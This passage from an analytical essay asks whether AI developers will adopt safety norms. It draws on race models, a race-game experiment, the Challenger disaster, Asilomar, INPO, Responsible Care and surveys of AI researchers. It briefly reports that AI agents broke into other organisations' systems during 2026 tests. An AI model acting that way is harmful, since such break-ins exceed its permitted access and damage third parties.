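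Fudenberg and Koh partly support Shah. In their model, safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the fastest possible development speed, and danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race, but it is one for both to keep pace with safety knowledge. Between these values, either outcome is possible. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

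At a hazard of 0.9, both firms in this example would be better off if both kept to the safe pace. But a leader that slows down against a rival that will race regardless gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so neither firm wants to slow down first. A shared norm could matter a great deal here, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Expectations matter less if the hazard is very low or very high.

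All this assumes that the people in charge judge the danger correctly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to pause, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. Officials may judge these factors very differently. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, wrote about military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Shah expected decision-makers to be more cautious than that.

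His reply also doesn't cover lesser harms. OpenAI imagines a company that rushes out drone software with a feature that supposedly explains the drone's decisions. The explanations are misleading, and regulators lack the expertise to notice before a serious accident. The company may pay a fine and lose customers, but it survives, and much of the harm falls on others. This weakens the case for expecting small failures to teach developers caution, because developers often lose least from small failures.

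### What people do in a race game

Hardly anyone had tested these models on people before *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved her one step, or unsafe development, which moved her one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending, for an average of nine rounds, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game. Players who chose unsafe development more often had a higher chance of a setback that wiped out their earnings, and the maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

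The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, though they had predicted safer play at the higher risk. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponents' last moves did. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

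Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated. The players also risked only their own earnings, so the results don't show how they would treat outsiders' safety. Still, participants were more likely to switch to safe play after their opponent played safe, which suggests that people may copy a rival's caution as well as her recklessness.

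### How an organisation gets used to danger

Safety effort can also decline inside an organisation without anyone deciding to take a risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the 1986 Challenger disaster because she expected to find misconduct, with managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Instead, she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

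The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers couldn't monitor the seals in flight, so they examined them after the shuttle returned, fixed what had gone wrong and flew again. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Hours before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). They didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and their own managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. At liftoff it was 36°F (2°C).

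Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. She writes that engineers and managers together found a way to "carry on as if nothing was wrong" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*). Schedule pressure was only one cause. PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, lists two others she identified: groups inside NASA kept knowledge to themselves, and people explained away test results they didn't want.

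This is a reason to doubt that repairs add up to a safety culture. At NASA, repairs that seemed to work helped convince people that they had the danger under control. An AI company that adjusts a filter after each failure and sees no disaster could draw the same conclusion. The Challenger disaster did not fix the problem at NASA. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and another seven astronauts died. Columbia Magazine reports that the investigation board, which had invited Vaughan to join it, echoed the findings about Challenger.

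David Manheim, who studies AI policy, lists further obstacles specific to AI. People pay more attention to a hazard when they face it every day or when a failure would hurt them personally, but most serious AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. Other industries maintain their safety cultures with routines such as checklists and drills, but these suit familiar dangers, and few people know what a checklist for an unfamiliar danger should contain. Airlines also understand that flights will stop if there is a safety problem, and Manheim sees no such understanding at AI companies.

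He traces some of the difficulty to where the field got its habits. Universities taught AI researchers to value openness, and few academics think about risks from their own work. Start-ups taught researchers to move fast. Companies then hire few people who care about safety culture, so a chief executive who wants one has few colleagues to build it with, and a culture is hard to change once it has formed.

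The break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 weaken one item on this list, because serious failures are no longer only in the future. But the developers still didn't bear all of the harm, because the agents broke into other organisations' systems. Since routines are lacking, Manheim suggests deliberately looking for future hazards and having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Even where people treat audits as a formality, he thinks the results can at least make a company's carelessness common knowledge, so that its competitors and customers don't have to guess.

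## How safety norms formed in genetics, nuclear power and chemicals

People in three fields that faced similar pressures developed their own safety norms. Geneticists agreed on theirs before anyone was harmed. American nuclear operators acted after an accident that released little radiation but frightened the country, and chemical companies acted after one that killed thousands. The fields differed in how old they were when the norms formed, who pushed for them, what made people comply and how much good the norms did.

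### Genetics: a pause before any harm

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to move DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, rang Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted other colleagues and put the experiment on hold. Katja Grace notes in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that the scientists who raised the alarm had no official responsibility for safety.

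Molecular biologists had been casual about germs until then. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes laboratories where people handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many had little training with dangerous organisms, though they knew that laboratory germs could kill. Berg discussed his plan with virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, in a building dedicated to scientists who had died of diseases caught in their research.

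An earlier attempt to set a norm had gone badly. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, worked with hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous, and he wanted anyone who received samples to acknowledge the danger and take precautions. In August 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then the head of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand over the viruses. NIH later backed a written agreement of the kind Lewis wanted, but according to Fredrickson, some researchers broke it. Individual promises were evidently too weak to restrain researchers competing for the material.

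A new technique turned these private worries into a public issue. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that pieces from different organisms can join to form recombinant DNA. When Boyer described what the enzyme could do at a research conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee to study the hazards, and to publish the letter. *Science* printed it in September.

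Berg led the committee, which met for one day in April 1974. In July it asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting in early 1975.

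Grace reports that everyone observed this pause, although nobody enforced it and some scientists disagreed with it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo arguing for tighter restrictions. This is good evidence for the view that researchers will restrain themselves. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and the scientists who proposed it kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. Laboratories could also continue most of their other work.

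The vote in New Hampshire also followed earlier discussions of the hazards. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily in 1971 where about 80 people, including Berg, argued until midnight about the dangers of genetic engineering. In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting of about 100 scientists on the dangers of tumour viruses. Grace connects Mertz's concern to her recent studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during a period of student protest. The norm formed without a campaign by outsiders, but some of the people who started it had been thinking about scientists' responsibilities for years.

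### From Asilomar to rules with force

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the research could resume. They disagreed from the start. A working group proposed detailed restrictions, but Watson, who had helped call for the pause, now wanted to end it without imposing them. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, asked whether anyone in the room believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard".

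On the last evening, lawyers explained what might happen if an experiment hurt somebody. One of them, Roger Dworkin, described how courts could hold scientists liable, and suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day.

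The central idea was containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes two principles: scientists should plan for containment when they design an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a weakened strain of bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Some experiments were too dangerous even with containment, and scientists were not to do them.

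An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. It circulated draft guidelines that July, and in August 49 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a letter accusing it of weakening what scientists had agreed at Asilomar. The committee settled on a stricter version in December (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*), and the government issued the guidelines in June 1976. The protest is some of the best evidence that a norm had formed, because these biologists were objecting to easier rules for their own field.

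The guidelines got much of their force from funding. Researchers had to follow them to get NIH grants, which most biologists in the field depended on. Companies didn't have to comply, but Grace says they apparently always did. She cites social pressure and adds that companies had more to spend on safety than universities did.

Scientists also feared that Congress would write the rules if they didn't. According to Robert Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Congress had two bills before it in March 1977, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. People at the time thought a law was inevitable, but none passed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which includes Harvard, went further than Congress by imposing a temporary ban and then setting up its own committee to oversee the work.

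One researcher soon had to repeat an experiment to comply with the guidelines. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat gene for insulin. To carry the gene into bacteria, he used a piece of DNA that NIH's committee had provisionally approved but NIH's director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent. After Ullrich's head of department discussed it with NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and cloned the gene again with a certified carrier, which worked less well and was less safe. The heads of the laboratories announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach.

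The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that when the story came out that autumn, rival scientists asked how the group had worked so fast. A team at Harvard was taking much longer over similar experiments. The rule had some effect, since the San Francisco group gave up a valuable result because of it. But the group's leaders kept quiet about a failure that colleagues could have learned from, and they followed the rule in a way that made the experiment more dangerous.

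### What Asilomar achieved and what it left out

The danger that worried Berg and his colleagues turned out to be close to non-existent, so it is hard to judge how well their precautions would have worked. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, although the weakened strain of *E. coli* was hardier than its designers believed.

She also shows why reducing the risk "somewhat" may not be enough. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions prevent half the harm if the organism gives people a stomach ache, but only delay the disaster by about a month if one outbreak could wreck civilisation.

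Grace is more confident that Asilomar improved laboratory safety in general, because it forced newcomers to learn how to handle microorganisms. As evidence accumulated, NIH relaxed some of the containment rules in 1978, and by 1980 most experiments needed only minimal precautions. Participants had expected to revise the rules as they learned more. A safety norm that can be relaxed is easier to accept when the danger is uncertain, though scientists also had an interest in concluding that their work was safe. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, noticed that researchers thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be.

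Critics object most to how the scientists defined the problem. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut and his colleagues Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha wrote in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that scientists at Asilomar narrowed the question to "the risks that scientists know best" and expected the public to defer to them. They noted that the organisers left biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. Ecological effects got hardly any attention, and the scientists did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which became the subject of a long and bitter dispute when companies began selling genetically modified crops.

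The scientists also kept the decision to themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." During the meeting, a group called Science for the People asked in a letter for the pause to continue until the public had more say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' independence for a while but eventually breeds distrust.

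Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, defended the narrow agenda to Grace, saying that the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right that a wider agenda would have made agreement harder to reach in three and a half days. But that also supports Hurlbut's complaint, because the researchers formed a norm quickly by leaving out the dangers they found hardest to agree on. Someone worried about deliberate misuse, or about who profits from a technology, could say that no norm formed at all.

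Asilomar is also weaker evidence for early action than its reputation suggests. Grace found no sign that anyone had prepared for recombinant DNA many years ahead, and Baltimore didn't know of anybody who had predicted the new methods. The organisers were busy with experiments that were already possible. They acted early relative to any possible harm, but only once the technique existed. Their example supports being ready to act quickly more than preparing decades ahead.

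### Nuclear power: one accident threatened every operator

The United States had generated nuclear power commercially for more than twenty years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged the company to warn other operators, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

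The small failure at Davis-Besse was a nearly ideal warning for preventing a larger one, because it was harmless and somebody understood it. But the utilities had no effective system for passing on what one plant had learned.

The US nuclear industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on well over a hundred interviews, describes an "appalling" state of safety before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards.

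Rees's title describes the operators' position. An accident at one plant could hurt all of them in three ways:

- The same regulator controlled every reactor. Within weeks of the accident, other reactors from the same manufacturer had to shut down for changes.
- Most people didn't distinguish between one utility and another, so a careless operator could turn the public against the whole industry.
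- Federal law made operators share the cost of a very large accident. If the damage exceeded the insurance of the plant responsible, every other operator had to contribute. From 1988 the bill could reach 63 million dollars for each reactor.

A utility therefore had good reason to care how safely other companies ran their plants. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, likewise says that the nuclear industry formed INPO out of self-interest. It adds that the oil industry's reputation also depends on its "lowest-performing members".

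INPO's inspectors include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know where the people running a plant are likely to cut corners. They watch operators at work, interview staff and grade the plant. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows chief executives how their plants compare with others, and few of them want their peers to see them ranked at the bottom.

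Bad grades also cost utilities money. The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, requires them to belong to INPO, and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Carelessness that might cause an accident in ten years can therefore raise a company's costs now. This partly solves the problem that companies don't pay for the danger they create for others.

Peer pressure could still fail until the regulator stepped in. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the utility, and its top executives soon left.

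American reactors did become more reliable. In 1980 a typical one had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the end of the 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO's contribution is hard to judge, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives protesters much of the credit for whatever safety culture developed. To oppose a plant credibly, they had to learn its faults in detail. The article also argues that this culture declined after Republicans in Congress turned against the regulator in the 1990s. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the campaign group POGO, accuses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of leaving serious safety problems unresolved for nearly twenty years.

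Events at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant give the critics some support. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the regulator had by then inspected the plant for more than two decades. Despite strong norms, its managers had put off the examination that would have found the hole.

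### After Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed that an accident at one operator's plant could also harm operators in other countries. Fallout crossed borders, and several governments stopped building reactors or promised to close them.

The quickest reforms dealt with emergencies. Within months of the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on two treaties, one requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and one on helping each other afterwards. Engineers changed the remaining reactors of the Chernobyl type to make a similar accident less likely. In 1989 nuclear operators from around the world, including the Soviet Union, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams to review members' plants much as INPO does in the United States.

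Binding commitments on everyday safety took longer, arriving only in 1994 with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Governments that join must report on the safety of their plants and answer questions from other members, but the convention gives nobody the power to fine a country or close a reactor for poor safety.

WANO had less power over operators than INPO did because no world regulator could close a plant, and insurance varied from country to country. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011, was a member. In response to the disaster, WANO reviewed plants more often. Operators had accepted the norm of learning from one another fairly soon after Chernobyl, but they applied it more strictly only after Fukushima.

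### Why other industries didn't copy INPO

Oil companies knew that offshore drilling was dangerous, and they had plenty of time to learn from the nuclear industry before Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The nuclear industry's watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had existed for thirty years by then. After the spill, a White House commission invited two INPO officials to explain how the "little-known" watchdog, as Claims Journal called it, relies on shared knowledge and criticism from peers. The commission's co-chairman said that any similar body for oil would have to supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it. In *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its report, the commission nevertheless argued that the industry's own commitment to safety mattered most.

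According to World Nuclear News, the model would not transfer easily. Only 26 utilities owned the country's reactors, so they could watch each other closely. They also competed much less than most companies do, because in 1979 American utilities generally supplied electricity in their own territories. A utility could tell another about a faulty valve without losing customers.

The developers of the most powerful AI systems are few as well, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, so one that explains a failure in detail may help a rival. Unlike the geneticists, they also don't depend on a single funder. A researcher who ignored the NIH guidelines risked losing her grants, while an AI company that ignores a norm can still pay for its own research.

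### Chemicals: a promise without penalties

Chemical manufacturing was more than a century old when gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. As with nuclear power, the public blamed the entire industry, and companies that had nothing to do with Bhopal expected stricter laws.

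Canada's chemical trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, followed in 1988. To remain members of the association, American companies had to promise to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and talking to people who lived nearby. Companies assessed their own progress at first, and the association did not require outside certification until the mid-2000s.

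Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They studied about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 American companies between 1987 and 1996. After Bhopal, Congress had required plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they released, so the researchers didn't have to rely on companies' claims about how responsibly they behaved.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Because large plants release more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make, they also estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release. A plant did well if it released less than that. This let them test whether companies in Responsible Care improved faster than companies outside it.

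Members improved no faster than comparable companies and may have improved more slowly. They also tended to pollute more to begin with. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company with a poor record can join to improve its reputation and then do little.

The comparison with non-members matters because the whole industry was cleaning up at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members cut their emissions by 40 per cent while non-members cut theirs by 45 per cent. The trade association could truthfully advertise a large improvement, although the programme might have contributed nothing. The study can't rule out that Responsible Care also led non-members to improve by raising expectations for all chemical companies, in which case the comparison would understate its effect.

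Later research supports the finding on pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data up to 2001 and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they find that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds.

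These results are compatible. A fire or explosion damages the owner's plant, injures its workers and gets into the newspapers, while pollution within legal limits mostly harms neighbours, who may never notice it. Members seem to have worked hardest on the danger that hurt them most. If AI companies behave the same way, they will take more care to prevent embarrassing product failures than harms that are hard to trace to them.

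### Comparing the three fields

The table compares recombinant DNA with the American nuclear and chemical industries.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off the change | A new technique, before any known harm | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984 |
| Age of the field | About a year for the technique, two decades or more for molecular biology | Just over two decades of commercial power | More than a century |
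| Who pushed | Leading researchers | A presidential panel and the utilities | Trade associations |
| Time to the first norm | 13 months to the pause | 9 months to INPO | About 4 years to the US programme |
| What enforced it | NIH funding and the threat of a law | Peer inspection, insurance and a regulator that could close plants | Association membership, with outside certification only later |
| Known effect | Better laboratory habits; effect on the feared danger unknown | Fewer emergency shutdowns, partly for other reasons | No faster fall in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |

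Norms formed in all three fields, which shows that researchers and companies sometimes regulate themselves, but outsiders had a part in each case. Even the geneticists, who came closest to acting unprompted, had a funder that could enforce their rules and a Congress that might have replaced those rules with its own. Anyone who concludes from these cases that AI will develop safety norms by default is assuming that governments will play a similar role.

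The table gives little support to the idea that younger fields reform more easily. Genetics, the youngest field, acted before an accident, but the nuclear industry moved faster after it had one. The chemical industry was the oldest and slowest, and its norm had the weakest enforcement. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a field's age from the effects of enforcement and the size of the shock.

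Geneticists began the pause 13 months after their vote in New Hampshire, but the final NIH guidelines came three years after the vote. If an AI system could first cause a disaster five years from now, and warnings arrive every two years on average, the formula used earlier gives an 86 per cent chance that a warning comes early enough for a reform as quick as the pause. The chance is 63 per cent for a reform as slow as the guidelines. With three years left, the chances fall to 62 per cent and zero.

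### Why these cases may mislead

Famous cases like Asilomar and INPO show that a safety norm can form, but they are a poor guide to how often one does. People remember them because something unusual happened, and rarely remember fields in which a few researchers raised a concern and their colleagues ignored it. If historians looked at every worrying technique of the 1970s, they might find many more failures like Lewis's broken agreements and few successes like Berg's pause.

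The witnesses also had a stake in how the story was told. Fredrickson directed NIH during most of the controversy over recombinant DNA, and Grace relied partly on what Berg and Baltimore remembered decades later. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos described three competing versions of Asilomar at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting. In the first, scientists governed themselves responsibly; in the second, they disrupted their own research for no good reason; in the third, a self-serving elite escaped outside control. The available facts fit parts of all three.

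The accidents were also survivable, so as evidence they have the same weakness as the falling accident rates Pinker cites. The geneticists are the only group here that prepared for a danger nobody had yet experienced. That danger turned out to be slight, so we can't infer from their success whether the same precautions would have contained a serious one.

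## Safety norms among AI researchers since 2015

Like the geneticists, AI researchers began to discuss safety norms before the harm they feared had happened. But the geneticists were worried about their own experiments, while much of the early pressure in AI came from philosophers, physicists and wealthy donors who did not build AI systems. These advocates have been active ever since, so each change in what researchers believe or do may be the result of someone's deliberate effort.

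### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a private meeting on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. FLI was less than a year old. Its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who paid for much of its early work. AI researchers from universities and companies attended, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely.

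FLI then published an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter was mild and didn't mention extinction. The accompanying list of research topics ranged from unemployment and the legal liability of self-driving cars to the control of machines smarter than people. Thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Signing meant only that a person thought safety research was worth doing, since four years later LeCun was telling Russell that obvious safeguards would be enough.

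The money probably mattered more than the signatures. Within days Musk pledged $10 million for research grants. FLI received about 300 proposals and in July awarded roughly $7 million to 37 projects, many of them led by academics who had not worked on AI risk before. This is among the clearest examples in the field's history of a deliberate effort drawing researchers into work on AI risk, although some applicants must have relabeled work they would have done anyway.

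The letter's effect on opinion is harder to establish. Russell, for example, had publicly warned about advanced AI before the meeting. But the letter could show researchers that respected colleagues shared a worry many of them had found embarrassing to mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described the worry as problems engineers could work on, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase it was never told to avoid. Some of that group had been thinking about AI risk for years, so the letter did not give them the idea, though it may have made it easier for them to publish.

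### Asilomar again, 2017

Two years later FLI took a larger group to Asilomar, where the geneticists had met in 1975. Participants voted on draft principles for AI, and FLI kept the 23 with at least 90 per cent support. One was the research culture principle that Conn later asked researchers about. Another, on race avoidance, was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the list, including Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI.

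Unlike the geneticists, the people at this meeting did not name any experiments they wanted stopped, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies were cutting corners on safety. Hassabis's company, DeepMind, and Sutskever's, OpenAI, later became two of the main rivals in the AI race.

Everyone Conn interviewed agreed with the principle on research culture. Joshua Greene pointed out that the principles were not legally binding and said that a good outcome was "not the default path". Susan Schneider, a philosopher, expected some governments to ignore the principle. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, loved the sentiment but wanted it followed by a sentence saying what to do. This agreement is weak evidence that a norm had formed, because nobody had yet had to give anything up for the principle.

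Shahar Avin thought good norms already existed, and described lively conferences, researchers who worked in both universities and companies, and bloggers who called out bad practice. He was most pleased that company labs published their work openly, which he thought was becoming a norm that put pressure on more secretive companies. None of this came from FLI. These norms were also about openness, and a field can be open without being careful.

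### What researchers say about safety research

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, each time asking how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. Researchers answered the newest survey in December 2024, but its results, presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out only in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more | Even odds of machines outdoing people at every task by |
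|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | just under half | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

AI researchers' support for more safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022 and has hardly changed since. After the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote, in a post reproduced by DailyAI, that the share of respondents who wanted "much more" of it was "way up since 2016".

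These figures come from a small minority of the people AI Impacts contacted. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. For the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, it sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and dropped those from people it had invited by mistake. If the nine in ten who didn't reply were evenly split on safety research, support would be about 52 per cent, not 72. Non-response could also have made support look lower than it is. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, defends the method and attributes some of the criticism to the group's terse description of the 2022 survey.

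The wording of questions also affects the answers. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the even-odds date was 2098. Answers to the safety question seem less sensitive to wording. In 2023, AI Impacts gave some respondents a version that listed work on bias as an example of safety research, and their answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

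The share of researchers answering "more" can stay at 70 per cent even as they come to want a higher level of safety research, because the question compares what they want with the current level. Safety research grew a great deal between 2016 and 2024, so a researcher who answered "more" both times was asking for a higher level the second time. The field also grew quickly, so some of the rise after 2016 may have come from newcomers who already cared about safety rather than from existing researchers who changed their minds.

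Researchers also disagree about which dangers the research should address. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, such as deepfakes, while 46 per cent had the same level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, who answered in their own words, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because a researcher can put a 10 per cent chance on human extinction or a similar loss of control, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, and still worry mostly about more immediate dangers.

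Researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily want slower progress. AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the latest survey, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced systems slowed down. That sample is too small, and was chosen too differently, to show a trend. Still, a safety culture means accepting delay, which only about a third of researchers seem to favour.

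The surveys probably also undercount the researchers whose habits matter most. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) includes some of them among the 25 leading researchers from companies and universities interviewed in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, so the people who take this danger most seriously may work for the companies creating it.

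### What researchers do

Researchers' publications are better evidence of a norm than their opinions. The best-known count of safety articles comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, which reported in 2024 that about 2 per cent of AI articles concerned safety, roughly 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. The annual number grew by 315 per cent over those years.

CSET defines safety research broadly as work that helps people understand why AI systems misbehave and make them reliable. This includes research on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone tampers with them) and interpretability (whether people can tell how it reached an answer). Most of this work would be useful even to people unconcerned about extinction. Counting only research on AI systems that might deceive or overpower people would give a much smaller share.

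Growth also looks smaller when measured as a share of AI research. If the whole field doubled while safety papers quadrupled, safety's share rose from about 1 per cent to 2. Paper counts are an imperfect measure, because companies leave some safety work unpublished and some authors add the word "safety" to please a funder or a reviewer.

The gap between 2 per cent and 72 per cent is still large, but the two figures measure different things, since a researcher can want society to do more safety research without wanting to do it herself. In the 2023 survey, a majority of respondents called the alignment problem (how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) important or among the most important problems in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. A reader in a forum discussion of the *2022 AI expert survey results* argued that researchers'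 support was necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for safety work to win more public backing. Their support may also not be sufficient to get more researchers to work on safety themselves.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

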